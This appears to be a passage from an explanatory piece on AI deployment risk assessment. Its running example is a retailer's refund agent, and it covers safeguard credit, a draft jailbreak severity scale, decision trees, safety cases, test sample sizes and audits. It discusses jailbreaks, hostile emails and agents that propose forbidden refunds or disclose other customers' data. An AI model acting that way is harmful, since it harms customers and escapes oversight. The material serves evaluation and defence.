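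The retailer can use the unfavorable end of the confidence interval for a condition it has measured. Staff who catch 70 of 100 planted refunds get credit for catching 60%, and staff who catch 700 of 1,000 get credit for 67%, so the rule rewards more testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among large AI developers, covers checking safeguards individually and as an integrated system, including under attack. A lower score should require both kinds of check, because safeguards that each work alone can still fail when combined.

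That is also the reason to limit total credit. The agent proposes forbidden refunds in 8.5% of cases. If staff miss 40% of them and the warehouse rule misses 2%, multiplying these rates gives a final rate of 0.07%, a 125-fold reduction that nobody has observed. Until it has tested the two safeguards together, the retailer could cap their combined credit at tenfold, which gives a rate of 0.85%. Ten is arbitrary, but a cap at least stops a company from reaching any rate it likes by listing more safeguards.

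Credit should also expire when the conditions behind it change:

| Change | Credit that lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tool and retrieval adjustments; the staff's catch rate, since the mistakes may look different | The full set of cases and the planted requests |
| New tool or wider permission | Any assumption about what the agent can reach | Attempts to pay or read forbidden accounts |
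| New data source | The retrieval adjustment | Tests with outdated and hostile documents |
| More requests per reviewer | The staff's catch rate | The planted requests |

Anthropic warns that the classifiers that screen requests to its Fable 5 model might change over time. A company that counts a supplier's filter in its adjusted score therefore needs an expiry date for that score, even if it changes nothing in its own deployment.

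### A severity scale that judgment can only raise

Anthropic has drafted a scale that restricts adjustments in one direction. It rates *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the dispute about severity behind it. Amazon researchers allegedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and on June 12, 2026 the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations, but the company and the government had no agreed scale for judging how much that mattered.

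The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published after the model's return, has four axes:

| Axis | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Gives attackers nothing that existing tools don't |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
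| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the risk, for example because one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak combines with other open findings.

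The rating can still fall when the rest of the world changes, even if the model does exactly the same thing. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops there and the level is CJS-0.

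Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other models already offer makes sense for attacks that people could carry out with other tools anyway. It works badly for the retailer, because a customer whose address leaks is no better off if competitors' agents leak addresses too. If all models improve together, each jailbreak may also add little and so score low, while attackers as a group become much more capable.

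The floor restricts only the last step, so an assessor who wants a low rating can still argue for low scores on the axes. An auditor should check a claim of zero capability gain most carefully, because it makes the other three axes irrelevant. The claim can be correct, as Anthropic's tests with weaker models suggest it was for Fable 5.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

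None of Anthropic's axes describes a particular deployment, so a CJS level is closer to a base score than to a finished one. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a different kind of event in a customer-service chatbot than in a model with autonomous access to production systems, and expects that most organizations won't adjust for the difference.

### The cost of never lowering a score

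A one-way rule overstates the risk wherever safeguards demonstrably work. If the retailer proves that its warehouse rule stops 98% of forbidden refunds but its score can't fall, it has paid for a safeguard and gets the same result as a competitor without one, so it may not pay for the next one. High scores also become less useful for setting priorities. The AI agent that re-graded 9,967 "high" cloud findings lowered 58.5% of them, so a rule against lowering would have left about 5,800 more findings rated high. Nobody has shown that all those reductions were right, but some probably were.

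A better rule is that measured evidence may lower an input, such as the share of bad refunds that get through, but an assessor's general impression may only raise the result. The retailer then gets credit for the warehouse rule but none for "a strong safety culture".

### Replacing the score with a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the CERT/CC method that OWASP is adapting for AI, does not use a score. Users of the version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assess whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control they would gain and how much the affected system matters. These answers determine which of four actions to take, ranging from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. According to Resilient Cyber, a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced CVSS-driven patching rules for federal agencies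 with SSVC.

A tree for the refund agent might have three questions:

1. Can the agent pay refunds or read other customers' orders? If it can do neither, approve it.
2. Does a person approve every payment and disclosure beforehand, and do staff stop enough planted bad requests? If so, approve it.
3. If not, does a tested rule outside the model block forbidden payments and disclosures? If so, allow a small trial. Otherwise, refuse.

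A manager can see from this tree which answer led to the refusal and what would change it, which is hard to tell from an AIVSS score of 8.9. But somebody has to decide how many planted requests are "enough", and the tree treats an agent that proposes bad refunds in 4% of cases the same as one that does so in 40%. It works best for deciding which deployments need a closer look.

### Writing a safety case

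A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities by dividing that claim into narrower ones and attaching evidence to each.

For the retailer, the main claim could be that the agent reveals another customer's order in fewer than 0.1% of cases. That would rest on three narrower claims: the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, no email can change who is logged in, and the agent's notes never carry details from one customer to the next. A reviewer who finds that the notes persist overnight would know that the third claim has failed.

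The drawback is that the people who want approval usually write the case, and good writing can make weak evidence look strong. Arguments can also go out of date. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of a cyberattack on a real network by itself. The developer of such a model can't argue that it lacks the necessary abilities, as the 2024 template does, and has to show that its safeguards work.

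### Testing the deployed configuration

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works on cyber defense, also concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, because the risk depends on the model together with its scaffold, tools and autonomy. Testing them together avoids modifiers and their prediction errors, and the sample sizes are manageable except for rare failures.

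The earlier 3/*n* rule for clean tests comes from the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failure, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* for a failure rate of *p*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that is 4.9%, hence the 95% confidence. A rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A test can allow for a few failures if it is larger:

| Failures in the test | Runs to support a rate below 1% | Runs to support a rate below 0.1% |
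|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The retailer has to set the number of test runs in advance. If it repeats a 300-case test with fresh cases until a run has no failures, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The zero-failure test also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time.

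The runs also have to be independent. Sending 30 emails ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent always reacts to the same email in the same way, those runs contain only 30 separate observations and can only support a claim that the rate is below about 10%.

To meet the disclosure limit of 0.1%, the retailer needs 3,000 runs with no disclosures. Staff would need 50 hours to review them at one minute each. The retailer could first run the agent without reviewers, since an agent that discloses nothing in 3,000 runs meets the limit without any adjustment for human review.

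A test with no failures is evidence only about the kinds of cases it included. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Resilient Cyber notes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, verified this independently. That is good evidence that the classifier blocks this technique, but it is very little evidence about the next one, which an attacker will choose because the classifier misses it. To guard against attacks, the retailer needs testers who keep changing their approach. It also needs a limit on damage, such as a daily cap on refunds, in case the testers miss something.

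### Checking the description

Whichever method a company uses, it usually describes its own deployment, and a favorable description gets the product launched. "Staff approve every refund" may mean that a refund goes through after ten minutes unless somebody objects. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a similar conflict of interest. Its author, Gleave, leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release, and reports that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set the timetable for fixes themselves. Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about AI companies owning the severity scale and suggests that OWASP's AIVSS project maintain it instead, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS.

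An auditor can check much of the description without trusting anyone's account of it:

- Compare approval and payment times in the payment log, which shows every refund that went out before a person approved it.
- Log in with the agent's own credentials and try to reach accounts it supposedly can't.
- Match the model version, system prompt and list of tools in the live system against those in the test.
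- Plant bad requests on days that the staff don't know about.

Where a check needs human judgment, a random sample is enough to expose a common problem. If 5% of approvals lacked the required evidence, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should pick the cases, because a company that picks them can leave out the bad ones without falsifying anything.

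### What official guidance asks for

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers of the most capable models should match the expected context of use when they evaluate a model, for example by using equivalent scaffolding and tools. This favors direct testing over adjusting a bare model's score. However, the duty falls on the model's developer, who can test typical integrations but not the retailer's particular mix of help pages, permissions and staff.

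METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety frameworks that draws mainly on that chapter (METR, 2025). The August 2025 version includes independent external assessments of models and a reassessment of the framework at least once a year or after material changes. For an agent whose tools may change every month, reassessment after material changes matters more than annual reassessment.

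The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to its deployment. This request applies to the retailer as well as the developer. NIST's guidelines on misuse take a *marginal-risk* approach, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares to asking how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. Like the capability-gain axis in Anthropic's scale, this approach requires testers to know what an attacker could already do without the model, and that baseline also needs an expiry date.
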